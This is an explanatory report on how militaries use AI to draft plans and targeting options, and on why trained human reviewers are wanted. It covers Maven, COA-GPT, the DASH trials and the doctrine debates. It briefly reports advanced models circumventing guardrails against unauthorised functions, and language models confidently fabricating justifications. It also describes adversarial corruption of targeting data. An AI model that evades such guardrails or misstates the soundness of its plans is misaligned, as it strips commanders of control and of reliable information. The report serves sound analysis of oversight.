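# Human review of AI-generated military plans and the competence it requires

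## What is an AI-generated military plan, and what does checking one involve?

An AI-generated military plan is a proposal for military action, drafted entirely or mostly by software, that specifies forces, timing and targets. It can be as small as pairing one drone with one truck or as large as a week of air operations. Checking it means finding out, before anyone acts, whether the named forces exist and can carry out their assigned tasks, whether the targets are what the records show, whether attacking them would be lawful, and whether the action would achieve what the commander wants. Armed forces made these checks long before they had AI, and the new software fits into a procedure they built for human-written plans.

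### How a staff makes a plan

A staff of officers who specialise in intelligence, operations, supply and so on usually does most of a commander's planning, then presents a choice of plans. *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial summary by The Lightning Press, describes the seven steps in American joint doctrine. The staff receives a task and works out what it requires. It develops several courses of action (COAs), or candidate plans for the same problem. It then wargames each one, playing it through against an enemy that reacts, and compares the results. The commander approves one, and the staff turns it into a detailed order.

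The requirement for several candidate plans is deliberate. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* requires the regional and functional commands to offer senior leaders multiple feasible options and to identify the risks for them. The Sri Lanka Navy's maritime doctrine rates wargaming as the most reliable way to understand and improve a plan, short of carrying it out.

What counts as a good candidate? The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a chart for planners, lists five tests:

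- feasible: the force can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources it has;
- acceptable: the result is worth the cost;
- suitable: the plan accomplishes the task and its purpose;
- distinguishable: the candidates really differ from one another;
- complete: the plan addresses every task.

A COA has to pass all five tests. The fourth, whether it differs enough from the other COAs, used to be a matter of staff discipline. It becomes more pressing when a program can write ten drafts in a minute, because the drafts may all express the same idea in different words.

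The joint air tasking cycle, which American headquarters use to plan each day's sorties, runs on a decades-old 72-hour timeline, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's analysts propose that software could shorten it.

### Where software enters

A decision-support system gathers information and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such systems from software that physically controls a weapon, such as the guidance that steers a missile in its last seconds. The uses it lists include mapping enemy units, choosing artillery targets, generating courses of action (COAs) and forecasting whether a COA will succeed. In staff work, software now summarises intelligence, ranks targets, drafts COAs and passes tasks to units.

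The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, covers much of that range. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to label drone footage. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and reports onto one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets and put a yellow box around each. A user can select one, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* calls the component that matches weapons to targets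 the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender".

According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than two thousand. Most of the work saved was probably fetching data rather than reviewing it. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, estimated that before such tools people spent about 97 percent of their time fetching data and 3 percent analysing it. Still, a person who carries a report from one terminal to another sometimes notices that it makes no sense, and far fewer people now handle each target.

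Drafting whole courses of action (COAs) is a newer use of AI. COA-GPT, an experimental US Army system, produces several for a staff to consider. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) uses it as the main example of AI in planning. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT as a research testbed in which leaders can convey their intent by drawing on a shared map.

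### Two kinds of program behind the plan

Software can arrive at a recommendation by calculation or by writing, and a reviewer has to check the two differently.

An optimisation program calculates. The textbook case is weapon-target assignment. Planners give each target $j$ a value $V_j$ and estimate the probability $p_{ij}$ that weapon $i$ will destroy it. The program then searches for the assignment that leaves the least enemy value standing:

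$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le 1$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 otherwise, and the condition on the right keeps the program from using one weapon twice.

Suppose a headquarters has two missiles and two targets, a bridge that planners value at 10 and a radar they value at 6. Missile A destroys the bridge with probability 0.8 and missile B with probability 0.6. Each destroys the radar with probability 0.5. Sending A to the bridge and B to the radar leaves an average of 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5 points of target value undestroyed. Swapping them leaves 7, firing both at the bridge leaves 6.8, and firing both at the radar leaves 11.5. The program recommends the first option because it leaves the least. If the planners had valued the radar at 1, firing both missiles at the bridge would have been best.

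A reviewer can redo this sum, but the inputs are harder to trust because $V_j$ is somebody's judgement and $p_{ij}$ may come from tests in better weather. Gallitelli gives the example of the American "body count" in Vietnam, where units inflated enemy losses to please their superiors and made every calculation based on the count unreliable. Models of whole campaigns are even less reliable, since they also depend on guesses about human behaviour. Probasco and colleagues cite research that found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated.

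Developers train a large language model on enormous quantities of text until it can assign a probability to each possible next fragment of a document. A planner gives the model the order, the intelligence summary and perhaps some worked examples. The model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats this, several thousand times if necessary, until there is a document with a mission statement, phases and a list of units. Nothing in that procedure corresponds to the constraint in the formula above. The model may well get the fuel right, and models have become much better at such things, but it produces the sentence "the tankers can support this" by the same process whether or not the sentence is true. CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it.

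Developers increasingly combine the two by building agents, which are language models that can call other programs, read the results and take further steps. An agent might draft a COA in prose, send the route to an optimiser and copy the answer into the text. This removes some errors, but a computed flight time and an invented one may appear side by side and look alike, so the reviewer needs to know which program produced each line.

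### Who is in the loop, and who is only watching

Writers on military AI classify systems by how much control a person has over them. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief gives the usual definitions, which are framed for weapons. A system with a human in the loop can use force only after a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it. A system with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without authorisation or supervision. Ukraine's Avengers platform, which can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week and leaves people to validate them, has a human in the loop. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot, has a human on the loop.

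The same distinction applies to plans. If software drafts a change to tomorrow's drone routes and waits for an officer to sign it, the officer is in the loop. If it sends the change to the units and gives the officer five minutes to cancel, the officer is on the loop, and the change stands if they do nothing. Official wording can fit either arrangement. MeriTalk reports, for example, that the Pentagon describes its new planning agents as "human-supervised".

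The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which human. The reviewer checks the plan for errors, and the approver is the commander or official with the authority to order it carried out. In a large headquarters these are usually different people, and the approver works from a short briefing and trusts that someone has checked the details. In a small unit, one lieutenant may do both. A human is in the loop whenever the plan needs the approver's authorisation, even if no reviewer has checked it. An approver therefore satisfies the definition even if they only assume that a review took place, or accept the plan because a machine produced it (automation bias).

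### One plan from request to execution

Suppose a corps commander has to keep an enemy armoured brigade from crossing a river for two days, and the staff has a Maven-like system with a language model attached. The example is invented, but it follows the planning steps and Maven functions already described.

1. **Request.** The commander states the purpose and the limits: no strikes inside the riverside town, and no more than a dozen long-range missiles. An operations officer enters this into the system. The commander can still narrow or withdraw the task. If the officer leaves out the limit on missiles, every draft will inherit the mistake.
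2. **Picture.** Image-recognition software marks forty vehicles near the river. An analyst accepts or rejects each label, and a rejected vehicle drops out of the plan.
3. **Drafts.** The model returns three COAs: destroy the bridge, burn the brigade's fuel depot, or hit the column where it assembles. The reviewer compares them with the supply records and the five tests and can send any of them back. One of them, say, relies on a missile battery that moved away last week.
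4. **Wargame.** Officers play the enemy. They find that the brigade has its own bridging equipment and would lose only a few hours if the bridge fell, so they can recommend against that COA however well it reads.
5. **Approval.** The commander chooses the fuel depot, or refuses all three.
6. **Target validation.** Officers check that the depot is what the records show and that they may lawfully attack it, usually with a military lawyer's advice. The software ranks the available weapons. Those officers can strike the target off the list or change the weapon.
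7. **Release.** An officer with the authority to do so sends the order. Until then, nothing has left the ground.
8. **Execution.** A pilot who sees civilians at the depot can break off, and headquarters can recall the aircraft. Most missiles offer no such chance after launch. Staff who watch the first strike on video can still halt the next one.

On paper, that makes eight points at which the plan can be stopped, but a real operation may have fewer. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a single user selects a detected target, compares weapons and orders the strike, which combines the second, sixth and seventh stages in one sitting. For a target that appears suddenly, a headquarters may also skip the drafts and the wargame and act on authority that the commander delegated in advance. Speed comes largely from merging stages like these, and each merger removes someone who might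 have objected.

### How widely armed forces use these tools in late 2026

Wide military use of AI is official US policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven projects to lead the way. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed testing and certification among the processes from which officials should remove obstacles. He wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public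 release, which would leave reviewers little time to learn how one model behaves before the next arrives. The memo's unclassified text sets no rule on who must review an AI-generated plan. It leaves existing policy in force but orders the Pentagon's AI office to bring that policy into line with the memo.

Agent Network followed in June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises commanders options "within seconds" and states that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Planning staffs also have their own tools. Scale AI's sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* credits the company's agents with that speedup and points to Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the Pacific and European commands. The figure is a vendor's claim about speed and does not measure the quality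 of the plans.

Maven has spread fastest. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and the war with Iran drove much of the demand. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts from 1 October to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands concerned. These figures are for people with access, many of whom may never draft or check a plan, because the Pentagon is also extending Maven to logistics, readiness and budget data, according to *Cameron Stanley*, ExecutiveGov's profile of the Pentagon's AI chief.

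After an executive order in September, American agencies also began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and in November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, with its mission unchanged (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Hegseth proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command in October, but it was still only planned in December (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

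Poland also signed a five-year contract for Maven in late November, worth about $300 million and covering every branch of its forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Polish defence ministry has promised that an authorised person will always make the decision to act, according to Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir*. That promise covers the person who approves an action, but Warsaw has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also provides for a reviewer.

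## Why do defence analysts want a trained person to check the plan?

In 2023 Justin Lynch and Ylber Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, argued that generative AI should write military plans but not execute them. Lynch, a former Army officer, headed the group's defence studies, and Bajraktari was a senior adviser; both were interviewed for Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT*. SCSP's experts wanted at least one well-trained person to check an AI-generated plan before anyone acted on it. Lynch thought it would be a terrible idea to send such a plan straight to a swarm of combat drones, though he considered it technically conceivable.

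The group described three tiers of use, from the easiest to the most ambitious:

1. **Content generation.** A model trained on military sources does ordinary chatbot work, such as summarising secret intelligence reports or supply inventories.
2. **Automated orchestration.** The model finds and calls up the right database or tool. Lynch said that an operations centre usually has hundreds of these and that its staff have time to learn only a few.
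3. **Agentic AI.** The software carries out some tasks itself under strict controls. It might send other programs to fill gaps in its information, or organise supply convoys.

The third tier is already a form of execution, so "write but not execute" is slightly oversimplified. SCSP's *Department of Defense Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a memo in its autumn report on the technology, goes further by proposing a platform that would complete tasks "semi-autonomously or autonomously". The one-page version, *Memo to the President and Congress on Department of Defense Adoption* (2023), refers to "partial or full autonomy". SCSP seems to require a person's decision for lethal force, but not necessarily for support work. This distinction is less safe than it looks, because errors in support work can also kill people, for example by sending a convoy down a mined road.

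Bajraktari's other reason for stopping short of execution was that the technology wasn't ready in 2023. The Pentagon has since begun to field planning agents, so the case for review now depends on five other arguments. These rest on different premises and don't all call for the same kind of reviewer.

### Errors that an expert can see

AI-generated plans contain errors that would matter in the field. Someone who knows the subject can find many of them by reading the draft, so that person should read it before anyone acts on it. SCSP compares this to the way any writer needs an editor.

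Lynch said the errors occur because a language model doesn't understand the tasks it lists and has only seen enough human checklists to produce a similar one. The argument for review depends on the errors, which Air Force trials have since counted, and not on this explanation. Gallitelli adds that a model can overfit, matching its past data so closely that it fails on new cases, and that it leaves out moral and human context. According to CSET's *Summary of “Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage”*, nobody can guarantee that a probabilistic system will behave exactly as intended, and in a crisis a badly trained or misapplied one could lead a government to escalate unintentionally.

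A high error rate is not enough to justify a check, and a low one is not enough to rule it out. Let $p$ be the share of drafts with a serious error, $d$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $H$ the harm from carrying out a bad plan. Let $f$ be the share of good drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects, $R$ the cost of each wrong rejection, and $T$ the cost of the time spent. The check is worth making when

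$$p\,d\,H > (1-p)\,f\,R + T$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of drafts are bad and that carrying one out does 100 points of harm. The reviewer catches half of the bad drafts and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good ones, losing 10 points each time. Reviewing a plan also takes time worth 1 point. The check then prevents 2.5 points of harm per plan, against losses of about 1.2. A reviewer who catches only one bad draft in ten prevents 0.5 points, so the headquarters would do better without the check. The same is true if better software cuts the share of bad drafts to 1 percent, because even the competent reviewer then prevents just 0.5 points. But if a bad plan does 1,000 points of harm, for example because it would kill a great many civilians, the competent reviewer is worth having even at 1 percent.

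So this argument would fail if the software were very reliable or the reviewers were ineffective, though the worse the possible mistakes, the more reliable the software would have to be. It also fails if the errors don't show in the draft. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, point out that AI systems increasingly rank and filter information before a person sees any of it. A reviewer who sees only what the program selected may find nothing that contradicts the plan, even if it is wrong.

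### The Thomas Becket problem

Lynch also worried about plans that contain no factual error. An agent, human or AI, might misunderstand an instruction and do harm while sincerely trying to help. He called this "the Thomas Becket problem", after the Archbishop of Canterbury. King Henry II of England, who had quarrelled with Becket for years, is said to have asked who would rid him of the troublesome priest, and in 1170 knights loyal to Henry killed Becket in his cathedral. Someone who tells a program to "eliminate" or "remove" a problem risks being misunderstood in the same way.

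Commanders never put everything they want into an order. Software can follow the wording of an order but miss its purpose, and a person who knows the purpose can notice the mistake. That person should therefore check the plan against the purpose before the plan is carried out.

In the earlier example of the river crossing, the commander ruled out strikes inside the town and allowed no more than a dozen missiles. A program could propose breaching a dam upstream with only four missiles, which would comply with both limits but flood the town. Any officer who knew why the commander had protected the town would reject the plan.

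The Becket story is weak evidence that software is worse than a human staff at interpreting orders, because Becket's killers were people and staff officers misread orders too. It better supports a pause between the order and the act. If the knights had first brought Henry a written plan, he could have refused it. A separate check would be less necessary if software reliably restated the commander's purpose and asked about doubtful cases before it drafted anything. A reviewer who knows only the written order is little help, because they have the same words to go on as the machine.

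Software may also go beyond an order it has interpreted correctly. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports instances of advanced models circumventing guardrails meant to prevent unauthorised functions, and counts them among the reasons the Trump administration became more cautious in June 2026. Reading the plan gives little protection against an agent that does things the plan doesn't mention, so engineers have to limit what the agent can access.

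### Deception and hacking

An enemy has good reason to feed a planning system false data or tamper with the program, and the resulting plan may look normal. A person who knows the situation from other sources may still notice that something doesn't fit, so defence analysts want such a person to check the plan before anyone acts on it.

In *Leadership*, an opinion article, US Army lieutenant colonel Huitt (2025) imagines an adversary who changes the settings of Project Maven's software so that it no longer recognises buildings, people or weapons correctly. He cites experiments published in 2017 in which classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified between 84 and 96 percent of inputs that researchers had altered in ways people could not see. Those classifiers are long out of date, so the percentages mean little now. But the alterations fooled the software and not people,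 which suggests that an analyst who looks at the original image has a real chance of catching the software's error.

The reviewer of a finished plan may never see the original image, only a symbol on a map. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (Shanahan, 2024) describes an imagined war with China in 2035 in which attackers corrupt American training data and nobody discovers it until the models fail in the field. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who worked on Project Maven, but his scenario isn't evidence that this will happen. The argument for a trained reviewer would fail in such a case if all the reviewer's information came from the corrupted system, because even a well-trained reviewer would have nothing to compare the plan with.

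Huitt's example of a successful check is the Soviet officer who refused to believe a false warning of an American missile attack during the Cold War. This one case shows that a person can stop a false alarm, but not how often people do.

### Someone has to answer for the use of force

The laws of war bind states and people, and no court can try a program. If someone must answer for every attack, a person has to authorise it. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, columnist Joey Gagnard warns procurement officers against software they can't audit and says that "the algorithm made a choice" will not be a strong legal defence after an accident.

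Lynch said that everything SCSP proposed was "very firmly within 3000.09", the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the directive supports the demand for review less than that suggests. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which sets out the directive, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover a program that only drafts plans. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon. Annett and Giordano write that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI systems, which is more than the text requires. Allies' policies also differ. The Cove, an Australian Army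 website, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law.

Even the American wording may change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The legal argument has a larger gap, because a commander could be held responsible for an attack without seeing the plan, having authorised the system's use beforehand. If governments agreed that whoever switches the system on is responsible for everything it does, someone would be legally responsible and nobody would need to review individual plans. At present, however, Gagnard considers it legally unclear whether the developer, the operator or the commander is responsible for an agent's error, and Annett and Giordano expect responsibility to become harder to trace as authority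 spreads among designers, commanders and operators.

Gagnard also warns that if superiors punish a commander for overruling the software and then losing the battle, other commanders will learn to do whatever the software recommends, and their signatures will be worth very little as a check.

### Checking takes less time than writing

A headquarters that has software draft plans and a person check them should still work faster than it does now. SCSP's experts conceded that adding a human check is slower than pure automation, but checking a draft takes a person much less time than writing one, and today's staffs write nearly everything by hand.

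That is plausible, but they offered no measurements, and much depends on what "checking" means. Reading a plan for sense may take minutes. Tracing every fuel figure and unit location back to its source could take nearly as long as drafting did, and ten drafts need ten checks. Annett and Giordano add that the time a new tool saves may at first go into verifying that the tool works, and that commanders in a hurry will be tempted to skip this. If a proper check takes about as much work as the old way of planning, the argument fails; a later section covers the times. Even if the argument holds, the comparison is with how the headquarters used to plan, not with an enemy who doesn't check at all.

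### Which arguments call for training

An approver with no special training can satisfy the legal argument in its basic form, because a general who signs a plan without reading it is still answerable for the strike. However, the Department of Defense, in its summary of the directive, asks people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to do so "with appropriate care", and it is hard to see how anyone could take care over a plan they cannot judge. This reason for training comes from the need for care rather than from the approver's authority.

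The best person to check a plan for the Becket problem is whoever knows what the commander meant. That is usually the commander, who may know nothing about AI but must see enough of the plan to notice the dam.

Catching errors and deception requires a trained person. Rank doesn't help anyone notice that a plan needs a tanker to be in two places at once, or that an enemy unit has appeared somewhere it could not have reached overnight. The time argument also depends on training, because a novice has to either look everything up or skim. These arguments justify the SCSP experts' call for a "well-trained" human and not merely a responsible one.

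Their enthusiasm for the technology conflicts with this wish for trained reviewers. Bajraktari praised tools that people can operate in plain English "without years of intense training or education". Such tools let many more people produce a plan without increasing the number who can judge one. In its memo, SCSP does ask the armed services to make working with language models, including writing prompts, a basic task for all personnel, and to create careers in AI and software. That would produce better users, but a skilled user may still be a poor judge of an air campaign. In Shanahan's imagined war, undertrained staff come to trust their systems far too much.

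Even Scale AI, which sells military planning agents, writes in a set of policy briefs that AI is unreliable without humans, and that only the expert judgment of military operators will keep increasingly capable agents safe to deploy. This is candid for a vendor, but it leaves the customer to catch the product's mistakes.

### What review costs against a faster enemy

One argument against careful review is that an enemy who skips it will act sooner, and if the side that acts sooner wins, the side that reviews carefully will lose the war. The US government now backs versions of this argument. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War declared that "speed wins" and ordered monthly reports on how fast its leading AI projects deploy and how much they shorten operations. It also set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. Officers whose superiors track how long operations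 take have a reason to shorten the review.

CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, a 200-year-old Napoleonic design, is too slow for a war in which AI agents operate in milliseconds. It recommends smaller staffs with AI support, partly because Chinese strikes could destroy large headquarters.

In its April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine, the Joint Staff foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries Bloomberg's account of the unpublished text. The revision is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and Britain is debating a similar relaxation. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the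 loop "for critical operational decisions", which leaves open who decides which decisions are critical.

Analysts first argue that a headquarters would still be faster than it is today even with human review, but that isn't enough against an enemy who has also automated. Shanahan argues more persuasively that AI in command is worth having only if it produces significantly better outcomes, and that speed counts only relative to the opponent. Bombing an empty depot quickly, for example, gains nothing. Gagnard adds that when one side's AI reacts to the other's, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds, so both sides would lose by removing the pause for human review. The June memorandum called for a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego has warned against any version that cuts testing time or curtails human judgment.

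Speed matters most in defence against incoming missiles or drones, where a reviewer may have only seconds. It matters much less for the river plan, which takes two days to carry out and leaves time for an hour's review in which someone could notice the dam. The doctrine's drafters acknowledged "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which they did not supply. But delay is also dangerous. One of several causes of the defeat Shanahan imagines is that nervous officials held up autonomous systems for years and had to risk more soldiers' lives instead.

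### Human review as a patch for insecure systems

People who want safer AI, rather than faster warfare, also criticise human review. Stuart Nelson of Plexal, a British innovation company, called it a "sticking plaster" in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article for Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). He argues that reviewers can't catch problems that are hidden from them. Enemies manipulate data, conditions in the field differ from those in the laboratory, and the explanation a reviewer reads is often AI-generated, so it may hide the flaw they are looking for. People also respond too slowly to supervise the more autonomous systems. A defence ministry that relies on reviewers to make up for these problems may buy a system it should have rejected.

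Nelson calls human review a necessary but temporary safeguard and wants it to become one part of a wider scheme of stress tests, continuous checks and sturdier design. SCSP's analysts could accept most of that. Their memo also asked for models that researchers with security clearances can inspect and that are protected against leaks of their training data, and for a new unit to experiment with the models before wider use. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a reviewer becomes less necessary as the engineering improves.

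How much a reviewer adds depends on whether tests and reviewers miss different things. Suppose testing and better design prevent ninety out of a hundred flawed plans, and a reviewer catches half of the remaining ten. Five flawed plans will go ahead. But if those ten got through because the underlying data were false, and the reviewer sees only the same data, all ten will go ahead. Independent information would then help more than a second reviewer.

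Nelson proposes systems that refer decisions to a person only when it truly matters, which would spare reviewers much routine work. But the software would have to identify the doubtful cases itself, and it would not flag a plan built on false data that it had treated as true.

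## How often are AI-generated plans wrong, and in what ways?

The US Air Force has published two figures, about 30 percent and 3 percent, that amount to error rates for AI-generated plans. Each is for one company's software on one narrow task in a simulated battle. Both come from a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which the Air Force runs at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Companies spend about two weeks there writing software alongside battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

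The method goes back to DASH-1, in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official press release, describes two runs. Battle managers worked through one scenario with only their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, and an assessment team compared the two runs for speed and accuracy. The teams with software made decisions seven times faster on average, and the colonel in charge said the machines' errors were on par with human errors.

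### DASH-2: fast drafts with subtle errors

In July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon system for destroying an identified target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the group behind the trials, told reporters that staff working by hand wrote three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes, while software generated ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference in speed. But Claude added that not all of the software's COAs were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather.

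The official release was more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reported that the software was about as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of the recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

The two accounts are compatible. We can't judge how often the software was wrong from its parity with humans unless we know how often the humans were wrong, and the Air Force didn't publish that for DASH-2. If hurried battle managers also produced many unworkable plans, software could match them and still need checking. The 70 percent figure applies to one vendor, according to a statement from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group, reported in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The 90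 percent figure is an estimate of how the corrected program would have performed, and nobody has reported running that version.

The gain in speed also depends on which steps were timed. Ohlund put it at 16 times, far below 400. One participant told DefenseScoop that the task took about ten minutes without the tools, so a gain of 16 times would cut it to just under 40 seconds. That would be consistent with timing the person's choice as well as the program's output, but the Air Force hasn't explained the difference between the two figures.

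Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 percent were invalid, about 90 solutions per problem would be unusable. But a commander needs only one good plan, and the tools ranked their solutions, so the most useful figure would be how often the top-ranked one fails, which the Air Force also didn't publish.

### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48

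The next trial, in September 2025, was harder. The software had to draft full sequences of action, including supporting aircraft, refuelling, routes and timing, for problems ranging from an airstrike to the protection of a disabled and drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British battle managers worked on the same kind of problem. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, they took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options met the same standard.

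Ohlund gave most of the caveats himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Participants had an hour to solve problems well outside their normal training, and the exercise was deliberately stressful. They worked from about 20 pages of documents that they had read beforehand. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Others were more senior, Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Many participants forgot or misremembered the weapons data, while the best programs retained all of it. The 48 percent therefore describes people working in a hurry on unfamiliar problems. A staff doing its ordinary job on its own networks might do much better.

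The winning software's developers had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing so that the program could use them. The organisers simulated the weather by hand, announcing closed airfields and delays, because the simulation couldn't fully include it. The one error that Claude had described from DASH-2 was due to weather, so the 97 percent figure is weak evidence that the software had stopped making that kind of mistake.

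Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output of the kind language models produce. A plan without hallucinations can still fail, for example by combining true facts badly. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions", by which she meant good starting points that still needed work. Her figure is an impression of how finished the drafts were, not a measurement.

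### What the Air Force has not published

The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), issued before DASH-3, told companies that they would be assessed on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience, the same criteria the Air Force had listed for DASH-2. Neither notice gives a rule for scoring a plan as viable, though bidders received further details separately. The 711th Human Performance Wing, a military research unit, collected data on the operators in DASH-2, but the public accounts don't name the people who scored the plans in either trial. They also don't state whether the scorers knew which plans came from software, whether they agreed with one another, or how many plans they scored. The published percentages count all failed plans alike, whether a plan needed a small correction or would have lost the aircraft.

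The Air Force also withheld the scores of the other DASH-3 systems. The 97 percent belongs to the best of the field, whereas the 48 percent appears to cover the human planners as a group. Picking a winner after the event inflates its score. Suppose that seven tools are equally good, that 90 percent of each tool's plans are viable, and that judges score 30 plans from each. The chance that a given tool gets at least 29 right is

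$$0.9^{30} + 30 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{29} \approx 0.18$$

and the chance that at least one of the seven does so is $1 - 0.82^7$, or about 75 percent. A headline of 97 percent would then be the likely result even though every tool had a true rate of 90. With 300 plans each, the chance of so flattering a score falls below one in a thousand, which is why the missing number of plans matters. Luck of this kind could not lift a tool from 48 percent to 97, however. The best software almost certainly did beat these planners on this task.

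Reports on later trials still don't give figures for how often the plans were wrong. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools, one to identify what was happening, one to match forces to the situation and one to draft COAs. A captain reported finishing five or six tasks in the time that one had taken. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way and gave no viability figure. Linked tools can pass errors along. If each of the three is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. Drafting COAs is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' DASH-3 tools was ready for operational use. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers the latest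 DASH, held in July 2026. It describes scenarios written by veteran operators and software that assessed each run as it happened, but it gives no accuracy figures.

### Four kinds of error

A reviewer can't tell from an error rate alone where to look for mistakes. The mistakes fall into four kinds, according to what the reviewer would have to compare the plan with to find them.

Some plans are impossible because they need more fuel, range, time or weapons than the force has. A reviewer with the right records can find this out by arithmetic. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame they watched at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. A team of officers used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players built on it and discovered the problem only 30 minutes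 into the game. One of them then defended the plan by saying "The machine said it was okay", and the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

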